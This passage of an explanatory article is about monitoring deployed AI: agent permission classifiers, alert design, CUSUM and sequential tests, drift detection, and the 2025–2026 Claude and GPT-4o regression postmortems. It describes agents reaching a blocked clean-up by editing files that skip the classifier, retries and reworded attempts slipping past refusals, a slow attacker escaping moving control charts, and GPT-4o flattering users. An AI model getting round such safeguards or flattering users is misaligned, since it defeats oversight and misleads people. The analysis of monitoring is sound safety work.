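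The miss rate also depends on the kind of action. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the same system with 128 requests that made the user's aim clear but left the target or the acceptable risk vague. Of the 253 resulting actions that changed something, 93 were edits inside the project, which skip the classifier. The classifier checked the other 160, missing 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocking 31.9% of the acceptable ones. Counting the unchecked edits as well, the system missed 81.0% of the dangerous actions.

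These results don't contradict Anthropic's, since Ji and colleagues chose hard cases on purpose. But a company whose staff often give vague instructions should expect error rates above the published figures. No threshold can fix the separate problem of unchecked edits. When the usual command for a clean-up job wasn't available, agents often got the same effect by editing a file.

### Most alarms about rare events are false

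Dangerous actions are rare in ordinary use. Suppose they make up one action in 10,000, and the classifier has the error rates that Anthropic published. A million actions would then give these results:

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 83 | 4,000 | 4,083 |
| Allowed | 17 | 995,900 | 995,917 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 83 out of 4,083, or about 2%. It stays close to 2% whether the classifier misses 9% or 30% of dangerous actions, so the uncertainty about the miss rate hardly matters here. Precision depends mainly on the false-positive rate and on how rare dangerous actions are. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, the same classifier would have a precision of about 17%.

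On the same assumption, the fast filter alone would catch about 93 of the 100 dangerous actions and block 85,000 harmless ones. Adding the reasoning stage avoids about 81,000 of those false alarms but misses about 10 more dangerous actions. That is a good trade if one miss does less harm than about 7,800 false alarms, which would add up to about 22 hours of waiting at ten seconds each. Some mistakes, such as deleting a company's live database, could easily be worse than that. Anthropic does not recommend auto mode as a substitute for careful human review of actions that risk such mistakes.

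### Making false alarms cheap

If people had to investigate all 4,083 alarms at five minutes each, they would spend about 340 hours to find 83 dangerous actions. In Claude Code, a false alarm usually leads to only one retry. The agent receives the refusal, the reason for it, and an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and asks the user. If no user is present, it ends the process.

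The 20-refusal limit is another reason to have the reasoning stage. An agent doing nothing wrong would reach it after about 235 actions with an 8.5% false-positive rate, compared with about 5,000 at 0.4%.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, uses a similar reviewer for actions that would leave its sandbox, the restricted area where it can work freely. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) illustrate its effect with 10,000 actions from internal use. The reviewer checked 720 actions, each of which would otherwise have interrupted somebody, and refused 7. The agent found a safer way in 4 of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other 3.

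Retries also give a dangerous agent more chances. If the classifier misses 17% of dangerous actions and each attempt is independent, an agent that keeps trying has a 43% chance of getting one through before its third refusal. The real figure could be lower, since the classifier will often judge similar attempts the same way, or higher, if the agent learns from each refusal how to word the next attempt.

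Counting refusals doesn't show how many were justified. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a refusal, and cites this as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". But at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one refusal. Gusto would have to read a sample of the refusals to estimate how many were justified.

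Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company later hardened the classifier, compared it with human reviewers, and made auto mode the default on most of its subscription plans in August 2026.

### Error budgets and burn rates

A behaviour target limits a rate over many actions, so it needs a different kind of alert from a classifier, which makes a decision about each action. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* describes a well-tested method for this, used by engineers who keep large websites running. An SLO, or service level objective, is a target such as "99.9% of requests succeed over 30 days". The remaining 0.1% is the error budget, the share of requests that can fail while the service still meets its target.

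A simple alert fires whenever the failure rate over the last ten minutes reaches 0.1%. It could fire 144 times a day even if the service still met its monthly target. Requiring the rate to stay high for an hour prevents many of these alerts, but a total outage would then cause 140% of the failures the monthly target allows before the alert fired.

Google's solution is to measure how fast the service is using its budget. The burn rate is the current failure rate divided by the permitted one. At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts exactly 30 days. Thirty days are 720 hours, so one hour at a burn rate of 14.4 uses 14.4/720, or 2%, of the budget, and at that speed the whole budget would last 50 hours. Google suggests these starting values:

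| Budget used | Period | Burn rate | Failure rate, if the limit is 0.1% | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 hour | 14.4 | 1.44% | Page |
| 5% | 6 hours | 6 | 0.6% | Page |
| 10% | 3 days | 1 | 0.1% | Ticket |

A page is an urgent message that interrupts the engineer on duty, at night if necessary. A ticket is a task for the next working day. Each alert also checks a shorter period, a twelfth as long as the main one, to confirm that the problem is still happening. Without this check, the one-hour alert would keep firing for almost an hour after a serious fault had ended.

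These values need adapting for the shop, whose target is at most 1% wrongful promises over seven days. Because an hour is a larger share of a week than of a month, a burn rate of only 3.4, or a wrongful-promise rate of 3.4%, uses 2% of the budget in an hour. If the shop handles 7,000 refund conversations a week, or about 42 an hour, two wrongful promises in one hour exceed that rate. At the assistant's normal rate of 0.4%, this would happen by chance about twice a week, and each time the alert would page an engineer unnecessarily.

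Google describes the same difficulty for any service with little traffic, and suggests measuring over longer periods, combining related services, or adding artificial requests. The shop could send the assistant test conversations with known right answers every few minutes. But if a fault affects only real customers, the successful tests can hide it by lowering the average error rate.

Burn-rate alerts also work poorly when the target is unusually loose or strict. If a team permits unhelpful answers in 10% of conversations, the burn rate can never exceed 10, even if every answer is unhelpful, so an alert set at 14.4 will never fire. At the other extreme, a service that permits one failure in 100,000 requests would use its whole monthly budget in 26 seconds of total failure, before anyone could respond. Google advises making total failure very unlikely in such services, for example through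 a canary release, in which each change goes to a small share of traffic before everyone gets it. If a change goes to 1% of users first, the same fault would take 43 minutes to use the budget.

If an automated grader counts the failures, the team has to correct for the grader's errors before calculating a burn rate. The raw flags from the shop's grader would give a burn rate of about 2.3 when the real one is 0.4, and the three-day alert would always be firing.

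### Who or what should respond

Paging an engineer is the most disruptive response to an alert, and engineers stop taking pages seriously if there are too many. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* recommends paging someone only for an urgent problem that they can act on and that takes thought to solve. If the right response is always the same, a program should carry it out.

Google's database service Bigtable once sent so many alerts that engineers spent much of their time sorting them and often missed the problems that affected users. The team temporarily relaxed its performance target and turned off email alerts, which gave it time to fix the underlying faults.

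For the shop, the responses might look like this:

| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| A reply contains another customer's address | Block the reply |
| A canary release makes clearly more wrongful promises than the current version | Roll back the release and open a ticket |
| The assistant's copy of the returns policy is more than a day old | Pass refund questions to staff and copy the policy again |
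| Wrongful promises are using the budget quickly, and the cause is unknown | Page an engineer |
| Wrongful promises have been slightly above the limit for three days | Open a ticket |
| The grader flags one conversation | Add it to the review queue |
| Customers ask more about refunds, but the answers are as good as before | Record it, without an alert |

The review queue suits cases that need human judgement but can wait, since reading one doubtful conversation a few hours late does little harm. Paging someone is appropriate when harm is growing and the cause is unknown.

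Automatic blocking makes sense when a mistake would be hard to undo and a false alarm would do little harm. Some actions are risky enough for a fixed rule. Engineers at the self-driving company Nuro, for example, forbid recursive deletion (deleting a folder and everything in it), whatever the classifier would decide. Anthropic also designed auto mode's classifier never to approve a category of actions called "hard denies", such as sending private code to an outside service. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

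When a system can undo an action, it can run the action first and then judge the result. The command "make clean" usually deletes temporary files, but in a project with a faulty or malicious build file it could delete the source code. A classifier that reads only the command can't tell which will happen. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built Caper, described in *Shall We Approve?*, which saves a snapshot of the agent's workspace, runs the command, and gives a separate model a short report of what changed. If that model rejects the changes, Caper restores the snapshot and sends the agent the reason.

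Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks with harmful behaviour hidden inside a tool, and on 102 "safe twins" that used the same command with a harmless tool. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% with six existing systems. This drop is too large to be chance. Caper blocked only one of the safe twins (1.0%), but with so few blocks, the true false-block rate could be several times higher. Caper improves on both missed harm and false blocks because it has better evidence, which moving a threshold can't provide. It can restore only the agent's own workspace, which is its main limit. It can't recall an email, for example, so it runs commands with the network switched off.

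Rolling back a whole release is a bigger step, and it works only if the release caused the problem and the previous version is still available. Going back to last month's model would not help the shop if the fault were an out-of-date returns policy, so the team should base automatic rollback on a comparison between the new version and the old one running at the same time.

A fallback keeps the service going in a reduced form while the main system is unreliable. The assistant might send a fixed reply that quotes the returns policy, save the request for later, or pass the customer to staff. The team has to check that the fallback can handle the volume. At five minutes each, 7,000 refund conversations a week would take about 580 hours, or 15 people working full time. A shop with three people on its refund desk could rely on them for an afternoon, but after that it would need the fixed reply.

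## How can a team tell a real change from random variation?

Suppose the shop starts grading a sample of all its assistant's replies, not only those about refunds, and counts any wrong or unhelpful reply as a failure. In the first month 5% fail, and in the second 6%. The assistant may have got worse, or the second sample may have included more failures by chance. If the team grades 500 replies a day and the true failure rate stays at 5%, the team will find 25 failures on an average day, but 18 on one day and 33 on another would not be unusual.

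### How many responses to grade

Before comparing two periods, the team has to choose how often it is willing to be wrong. The significance level is the chance of announcing a change when nothing has changed, and people usually set it at 5%. Power is the chance of detecting a real change of a given size, and the usual choice is 80%. With those settings, the number of responses to grade in each period is

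*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates. The consultancy Select Statistics uses this formula in its online calculator. The constants come from the normal distribution: 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance and 0.84 to 80% power. For rates of 5% and 6%,

*n* = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0564) / 0.0001 ≈ 8,150

The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the difference between the rates, so detecting a difference half as large takes about four times the data. Telling 5% from 5.5% takes about 31,200 responses in each period, and even then the team would miss one in five real changes of that size.

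Telling a 0.4% rate of wrongful refund promises from a 1% rate takes about 3,000 conversations per period, or 15 weeks of work for staff who read 200 a week. Comparing one sample with a fixed baseline takes fewer conversations, because only the sample's rate is uncertain. The shop would need about 1,200 if its baseline were exactly 0.4%, by the normal approximation described in NIST's *Sample sizes required*. But the shop estimated that baseline from only 2,000 conversations, and allowing for the error in the estimate raises the requirement to about 3,800. Reading more conversations in the first month would therefore have been worthwhile.

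A difference that passes the test is probably real, but the model may not have caused it. Anthropic ran one Claude model on one set of coding tasks and varied only the computing resources of the test machines. Errors caused by the machines fell from 5.8% of runs under strict resource limits to 0.5% with no limits. A team that moved its tests to bigger machines from one month to the next could easily mistake the resulting improvement for a change in the model.

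### Finding a fault that affects few requests

Averages hide faults that affect few users. Say a fault hits 0.8% of requests, the share that a routing fault at Anthropic affected when it began in 2025, and raises their failure rate from 5% to 50%. The overall rate becomes

0.992 × 5% + 0.008 × 50% = 5.36%

By the formula, a team needs about 59,400 graded responses in each period to tell a 5.36% failure rate from 5%. Within the affected group, it needs only about 12 to tell 50% from 5%. The normal approximation is rough for such a small sample, but an exact calculation supports this figure. If the group's normal failure rate is known to be 5%, three or more failures in 12 responses would occur about 2% of the time by chance and about 98% of the time with the fault present.

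To use this, the team has to split its results by something that separates the affected requests from the rest, such as the server, the model version or the user group. Suppose the shop's traffic goes to 125 servers, each handling 0.8%, and one of them is faulty. Checking 12 responses from every server would produce two or three false alarms in each round, because each of the 125 checks can raise one by chance. A simple remedy is to divide the 5% significance level by 125. Each server then needs about 28 responses, or 3,500 in all, which is still only a seventeenth of the number needed to detect the fault in the average.

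If the fault affects very long messages and the team splits its results by country, every country's failure rate rises by the same third of a percentage point, but each country has fewer responses, so the rise is harder to tell from random variation. It is therefore useful to record many details of each request, even if nobody looks at most of them until something seems wrong.

### Why checking every day multiplies false alarms

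The sample-size formula assumes a single comparison, made at a time the team chose in advance. Statisticians call this a fixed test. A team that runs one every morning on the previous day's responses has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, so the chance of at least one false alarm over 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%.

Testing a running total of responses each day causes fewer false alarms than testing each day's responses separately, because consecutive tests share most of their data. Even so, 20 evenly spaced checks raise the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 25%, and a team that keeps checking indefinitely is certain to get one eventually. This repeated testing is known as peeking. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, report that developers at Netflix did it with canary releases because they wanted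 to catch faults early.

The team could divide its 5% chance of a false alarm among 30 daily checks, as it did among the servers. But telling a 5% rate from a 6% rate would then take about 16,500 responses instead of 8,150, and the team would have to stop checking after day 30. Sequential methods are designed for repeated checking.

### Shewhart charts and CUSUM

The oldest of these methods is the Shewhart chart, which dates from the 1920s. The team plots one number per period and raises an alarm if it falls outside

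*μ* ± 3*σ*

where *μ* is the normal average and *σ* is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the number varies from period to period. With 500 replies a day and a 5% failure rate, *μ* is 25 and *σ* is √(500 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 4.9. The upper limit is 39.6, so the alarm fires at 40 failures. That happens by chance about once a year.

If the true rate rises to 6%, the average day has 30 failures, and only about 4% of days have 40 or more. The chart therefore takes 24 days on average to raise an alarm. It is slow because it evaluates each day separately, so a run of ten slightly bad days brings it no closer to an alarm.

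The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the evidence:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*), with an alarm when *S*ₜ > *h*

Here *x*ₜ is the number of failures on day *t*. The reference value *k* lies between the normal count and the count that the team wants to detect, so the sum tends to fall when failures are at their normal rate and to rise after a change. The sum can't go below zero, so a long run of good days can't hide a later fault. The university lecture *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) gives a formula for *k* when the data are counts of failures. For a rise from 5% to 6% in 500 replies, the formula gives 27.4. Setting *h* at 21 allows roughly one false alarm a year, about the same as the Shewhart chart.

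In this example, the true rate rises to 6% on day 4:

| Day | Failures, *x* | *x* − 27.4 | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | −3.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 28 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 22 | −5.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 31 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 27 | −0.4 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 35 | 7.6 | 10.8 |
| 7 | 30 | 2.6 | 13.4 |
| 8 | 26 | −1.4 | 12.0 |
| 9 | 36 | 8.6 | 20.6 |
| 10 | 33 | 5.6 | 26.2 |

The alarm fires on day 10, although no single day came near 40 failures. The team can also use the chart to estimate when the trouble began, which is the day after the sum was last at zero. Here that is day 4, so the team knows which releases to check first.

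On average, this CUSUM takes about 8 days to detect the rise, a third of the time the Shewhart chart takes. *Example of a Two-Sided CUSUM Chart*, a page in the documentation for the statistics program JMP, cites a 1976 result that a CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast as a Shewhart chart. Many teams run both kinds of chart. Shewhart charts do well with large, sudden faults, and a jump to 10%, or 50 failures a day, would usually set one off on the first day.

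### False alarms against delay

A team can describe any such alarm with two numbers: the average time to a false alarm when nothing has changed, and the average delay in detecting a change of a given size. Raising *h* lengthens both, but not equally. The table is for a shift of one standard deviation, with *k* half a standard deviation above the normal average. The thresholds and the approximation used to calculate the delays come from Bourazas's lecture.

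| Average checks to a false alarm | *h*, in standard deviations | Average checks to detect the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.2 | 4.9 |
| 200 | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| 1,000 | 5.1 | 10.5 |

With the higher threshold, false alarms become 20 times rarer while the detection delay only doubles. A team that gets too many CUSUM alarms can therefore raise the threshold with less added delay than it might expect.

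Small changes remain slow to detect even with sequential methods. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) uses CUSUM to monitor companies that host open-weight models, in case one that passed an earlier accuracy check gets worse. It finds that the detection delay is inversely proportional to the square of the drop in accuracy, so a drop half as large takes four times as long to detect. The sample-size formula has the same inverse-square relationship.

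CUSUM also works within a single answer. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) uses it to detect where a model's text stops being factual. Among the cases it caught, a CUSUM with a learned score reacted 11 to 13 tokens after the false passage began, compared with 31 tokens for a detector with the same false-alarm rate that checked each token separately.

All these figures assume that each observation is independent of the last, but live traffic often breaks that assumption. For example, a late delivery can lead customers to ask the shop the same awkward question for three days running. Bourazas shows that a chart designed to give one false alarm every 200 checks gives one every 38 when consecutive values have a correlation of 0.5. The usual remedy is to model how each day depends on the previous ones and chart the prediction errors instead of the raw counts. Xie argues that dependence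 is normal for language models, since users react to earlier answers and the system may feed their reactions back into later prompts.

### Confidence sequences

An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value if the team calculates it once, at a planned time. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each new observation, with a 95% chance that every one of them contains the true value:

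P(the true value is in *C*ₙ for every *n*) ≥ 0.95

The guarantee holds no matter how often the team checks the data or when it stops. Statisticians call such a guarantee "anytime-valid".

An anytime-valid interval, which a team can check at any point, is wider than a fixed one, which is meant for a single planned check. Lindon and colleagues estimate the whole distribution of a measurement, such as how long a film takes to start, because a release can make the worst cases much worse without changing the average. After 1,000 observations, their 95% band extends 4.3 percentage points either side of the estimate in the fixed version and 8.7 points in the anytime-valid version. The anytime-valid version needs roughly four times as much data to match the fixed version's precision at one planned moment, but it lets a team stop the test very early when a fault is large.

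One canary release at Netflix contained a bug that stopped films from playing on some devices, and a sequential test detected the drop in successful starts after 11 seconds. Another release made films start more slowly, and the test detected this at a 1% significance level after about 65 seconds. The size of the slowdown was still uncertain at 100 seconds, when the 99% interval for the increase in the median delay ran from 11 to 255 milliseconds. Netflix's older fixed tests would have taken 30 minutes or more to find either fault.

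These results depend on Netflix's traffic and on measurements that need no judgement about quality. The shop has about 42 refund conversations an hour, and somebody has to grade them. The shop could still use the same method for a canary release, along with a stopping rule that Lindon and colleagues add for good releases. The team sets a margin for differences too small to matter, and the test ends when the whole interval lies within that margin. Without such a rule, a test of a harmless release might never finish.

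Unlike CUSUM, confidence sequences and related methods also don't require a team to choose what size of change to look for. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) compared an anytime-valid monitor with CUSUM and another classical detector, both of which were given the true post-change failure rate. The monitor detected changes about as often without this information, except when the new rate was close to the permitted limit.

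### Combining a few human labels with many automated ones

The methods so far take graded responses as given. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine human grades with automated ones. Their estimate of the failure rate is

automated rate on the unlabelled responses + (human rate − automated rate) on the labelled ones

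For example, an automated grader marks 8% of 1,500 responses as failures. On another 100 responses, people find 5 failures and the grader finds 7. The estimated failure rate is 8% + (5% − 7%) = 6%. The Rogan–Gladen correction relies on error rates from an earlier calibration, but this method measures the grader's bias again with every new human label, so the estimate is right on average even with a poor grader. A good grader makes the estimate more precise, and the method can give the automated labels more weight the better they have matched the human ones so far.

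The monitor computes an anytime-valid lower bound on the average failure rate since launch. It raises an alarm when that bound exceeds an upper bound on the baseline rate plus a tolerance the team chose.

In one test, a small Qwen model answered questions from several public benchmarks, and the monitor received one human label and 15 automated ones at each step. The questions became harder from step 200, and the true average crossed the limit at step 280. The monitor raised the alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 when it used only the human labels. The automated labels therefore cut the delay from about 250 steps to 220. With GPT-4.1, a better labelling model, the alarm came at step 450 on average. In a separate test on images, a monitor with no human labels never raised the alarm during the experiment.

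The gain is modest, and the delay is long either way. The test also allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm over the monitor's lifetime, and a stricter limit would delay alarms further.

Averaging since launch further delays detection the longer a system has worked well. Suppose the baseline failure rate is 5%, the tolerance is one percentage point, and the rate suddenly doubles to 10%. If the rate doubles after 1,000 steps, the average takes another 250 steps to cross 6%. If it doubles after 10,000 steps, the average takes another 2,500. Zhang, Cai and colleagues chose the average because they wanted to detect lasting decline rather than brief spikes. A team that also cares about sudden faults could run a CUSUM alongside it, since a long record of success does not delay a CUSUM's alarm.

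### Detectors tuned on one model and used on another

A detector tuned on one model may be unreliable on another. In a November 2026 experiment reported in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) gave three models 100-turn conversations on topics such as warehouse stock, with a question at every turn that had one exact answer. In some conversations the questions became harder at a scheduled point, which left 33 turns to detect the drop in accuracy. Şenol tuned a CUSUM rule on GPT-4o-mini and applied it unchanged to two other models, where it detected the drop in 6 of the 18 such conversations with Llama-3 70B and 1 of the 18 with Gemma 3 12B.

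With 18 conversations each, these rates are imprecise, with 95% intervals of about 16% to 56% and 1% to 26%, but both rates are far below what a team would want from an alarm. A rule based on the coherence of the model's reasoning instead of its accuracy fired more often, in 11 and 16 of the 18 conversations, but it also fired in 6 and 3 of 12 conversations where the difficulty had not changed.

The CUSUM rule failed partly because of a design fault. It averaged 20 turns and then ignored its first 20 averages, so it could not raise an alarm before turn 40, but some of the scheduled changes came at turn 34. Şenol later tried a version without this delay, again tuned on GPT-4o-mini. With Llama, it caught 14 of the 18 drifting conversations but also raised alarms in 3 of the 12 stable ones, a rate of 25% against a target of 5%. It had raised none in stable conversations on GPT-4o-mini. The new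 version improved detection, but a threshold tuned on one model still gave too many false alarms on another.

The other part was a shortage of data, since a single conversation supplies only one right or wrong answer per turn. Şenol calculates that if accuracy starts at 80%, the smallest drop a 20-turn average from one conversation can reveal is 24 percentage points, at 5% significance and 80% power for a single look. Averaging over six conversations lowers this to 10 points, and averaging over 18 lowers it to 5. In simulations of the actual detectors, which check at every turn, the detectors needed a drop of about 50 points in a single conversation, while the scheduled drops were 10 to 30 points.

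When Şenol pooled six conversations at a time, CUSUM detected all three kinds of scheduled change in both models. Şenol had only two stable pools per model to test for false alarms, and one of the four set off the alarm, so the false-alarm rate with pooling is practically unknown.

I think the result counts against alarms on single conversations, and against borrowed thresholds, more than against CUSUM itself. The shop's daily count pools 500 replies rather than tracking a single conversation. The three models are much less capable than those of late 2026, and the tasks were all arithmetic and record-keeping. But the lesson about thresholds probably still applies, because a new model can have a different normal failure rate and different day-to-day variation, and *k* and *h* depend on both.

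### When the baseline is already getting worse

Every method here compares current behavior with a period when the system was assumed to be healthy. Şenol's main experiment had no such period. When prompts included the full conversation history, the models' accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even in conversations where the questions never became harder. Those conversations were supposed to provide the detectors' stable baseline. When the detectors monitored accuracy, most configurations had no threshold that kept false alarms to 5%.

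Other signals did not help. As GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8%, a score for how similar its repeated answers were rose from 0.94 to 0.98, which a dashboard would have shown as an improvement. The answers were consistent because the model kept using the same wrong record of the stock.

The same problem can occur in a live service over a longer period. Suppose the shop's failure rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a week, and the team compares each week with the one before. Telling 5.0% from 5.1% takes about 750,000 graded responses per week, so the team will never see a significant change, even though the rate doubles in a year. If the team instead compares each week with the original 5%, the difference reaches one percentage point after ten weeks, and 8,150 responses per period are enough to detect it.

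A fixed baseline can cause false alarms when a system is supposed to change. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) shows this in simulations of five AI agents that learned from each other's answers. Some of the correct answers changed over time, so a healthy group had to change too. A Shewhart chart with limits fixed early on kept raising alarms about this ordinary learning, while a chart that recalculated its limits from the latest 200 steps raised few. The moving chart also clearly detected an agent whose answers turned bad over 10 steps. When the change took 800 steps, however, the limits moved with it and the chart raised few alarms, even though the other agents' accuracy settled at a lower level. The paper proves that a slow enough attacker can escape this kind of moving chart, and conjectures that every monitor faces some version of this trade-off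 between tolerating normal change and detecting gradual harm.

The shop can run both comparisons, and it also has a safeguard that the simulated agents lacked, because its behaviour target is an absolute limit based on what customers can tolerate rather than the assistant's performance last month. A slow decline will eventually cross that limit, even if the baseline moves. The team should also check the baseline period against the target before using it, preferably with human labels, because a baseline taken from a month of bad service would make bad service look normal.

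A team that deliberately changes its model needs a new baseline straight away. In one experiment in *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, a model with 0.5 billion parameters replaced one with 1.5 billion in a system that was supposed to miss no more than 10% of the time. The miss rate was 9.9% when the system was calibrated on fresh data from the new model, but 16.4% when it was calibrated on the old model's scores.

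## Why have serious regressions gone unnoticed for weeks?

Sequential tests and control charts help only if a team measures the quality that gets worse and acts when the measurement changes. A regression is a change that makes a working system worse. Between April 2025 and April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had three serious incidents of this kind, involving seven separate changes, and both published detailed accounts of them.

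| System | Change | Release | Fix or rollback began | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 Aug 2025 | 4 Sept | 30 |
| Claude | Corrupted output | 25 Aug 2025 | 2 Sept | 8 |
| Claude | Compiler fault in token selection | 26 Aug 2025 | 4 Sept | 9 |
| ChatGPT | Excessively agreeable GPT-4o update | 24 Apr 2025 | 28 Apr | 4 |
| Claude Code | Lower default reasoning effort | 4 Mar 2026 | 7 Apr | 34 |
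| Claude Code | Earlier reasoning repeatedly discarded | 26 Mar 2026 | 10 Apr | 15 |
| Claude Code | Limit on the length of replies | 16 Apr 2026 | 20 Apr | 4 |

### Claude, August and September 2025

In summer 2025 Anthropic was preparing servers to let Claude Sonnet 4 take in up to a million tokens at once. From 5 August, a routing fault sent some shorter requests to those servers, which gave worse answers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, and unintentionally sent many more short requests to the million-token servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

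By then Anthropic had introduced two more faults. On 25 August it deployed a wrong setting to servers that run on TPUs, Google's AI chips. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an answer to a question in English might contain a Thai greeting, and code might contain obvious syntax errors.

The compiler fault goes back further, to December 2024, when engineers noticed that Claude sometimes dropped the most likely token. A compiler translates engineers' code into instructions for a chip. Claude's token probabilities were 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some of the calculations to 32 bits to save time. Two parts of the program could then get different answers for which token was most likely. The engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the code to fix the cause and removed the workaround, without knowing that the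 workaround had also been hiding a fault in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the shortcut returned completely wrong results.

This fault was hard to reproduce. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. Batch size varies with traffic, so an engineer who reran a failed prompt on a quiet server could easily get a good answer.

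Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not tell their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, as the complaints became more frequent and persistent. It fixed the compiler fault on Claude Haiku 3.5 with a rollback on 4 September. It then noticed complaints about Claude Opus 3 that fitted the same fault, and rolled that model back on 12 September. The routing fix reached all of Anthropic's own services by 16 September, six weeks after the routing fault began.

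### Why Anthropic's checks did not find the faults

Anthropic was already using benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and canary releases. It says the evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. For example, if a corrupted token breaks a line of code, the model may repair it, and the result then passes a benchmark that scores only the finished program, even though a user would have seen the mistake and waited for the repair.

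Where the evaluations ran probably mattered too. A test that goes straight to a correctly configured server can't detect that the load balancer is sending customers to other servers. Anthropic later promised to run evaluations continuously on its actual production systems to catch problems such as the load-balancing error.

The small share of affected requests explains only the early part of the delay. When 0.8% of requests were misrouted, even a severe fault would hardly have changed the overall failure rate. But the share later reached 16%. If those requests had failed half the time instead of the usual 5%, the overall failure rate would have been about 12%, which a few hundred graded responses would reveal. Anthropic has not published how much worse the misrouted answers were, so the real effect may have been smaller.

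Together, the three faults looked like random variation because they affected different people in different ways. Corrupted output affected Opus 4 and 4.1 for three days and Sonnet 4 for eight. Customers who used Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud service did not get corrupted output, and misrouting there peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and below 0.0004% on Google's. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted during the incident. Routing was also "sticky", so a user whose first request went to the wrong server would probably stay on it for the follow-up messages. One programmer could therefore have repeated problems while a colleague using the same model noticed nothing.

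Splitting the results by server type would have separated the affected requests from the rest, but someone had to suspect the servers first. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them to that day's load-balancing change, because such changes are routine. A chart that estimates when a problem began is of little use if engineers consider only the changes they expected to affect quality.

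### Privacy as a limit on diagnosis

To find the cause of a bad answer, engineers usually want to read the conversation. Anthropic's internal controls limit how and when its engineers can read conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback. The company says these limits protected users but kept engineers from the examples they needed to identify and reproduce the faults.

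The controls probably hindered diagnosis more than detection. A program can count the short requests that reach long-context servers, or the Thai characters in answers to English questions, without showing anyone a conversation. Such counts would have revealed that something was wrong, and the routing count would also have revealed the cause. They would have helped less with the compiler fault, because engineers needed the particular prompts and conditions that triggered it.

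Anthropic asked users to keep reporting bad answers through a command in Claude Code or the thumbs-down button, and promised better tools for investigating those reports without weakening privacy. Engineers can't calculate a reliable failure rate from voluntary reports, but they have permission to read the examples in them.

### GPT-4o, April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. It even told one user that a "soggy cereal cafe", a business idea the user had proposed as a joke, had potential.

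OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the behaviour to training. OpenAI scores a model's responses with several reward signals and adjusts the model to produce more of what scores well. The update included fresher data, changes to memory and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

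Before release, the update did well on offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test prompts. It also did well in an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their ratings and usage with everyone else's. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries (*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, 2025) that users in the test were more likely to return daily to the new version, known internally as HH.

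The A/B test had little chance of catching the fault, because flattery raises the numbers the test measured. OpenAI had also used ratings in training, so the test favored the same behavior that training had encouraged. Testing HH on ten times as many users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had published guidelines telling its models to avoid it, and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

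The only contrary evidence came from people. OpenAI has experienced staff talk to each new model and judge how it behaves, which it calls a "vibe check", and some of them thought the update felt slightly off. Accounts differ on how specific the staff's concerns were. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in particular. These accounts could both be true if the discussion never became a formal test result. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers rather than the testers' impressions.

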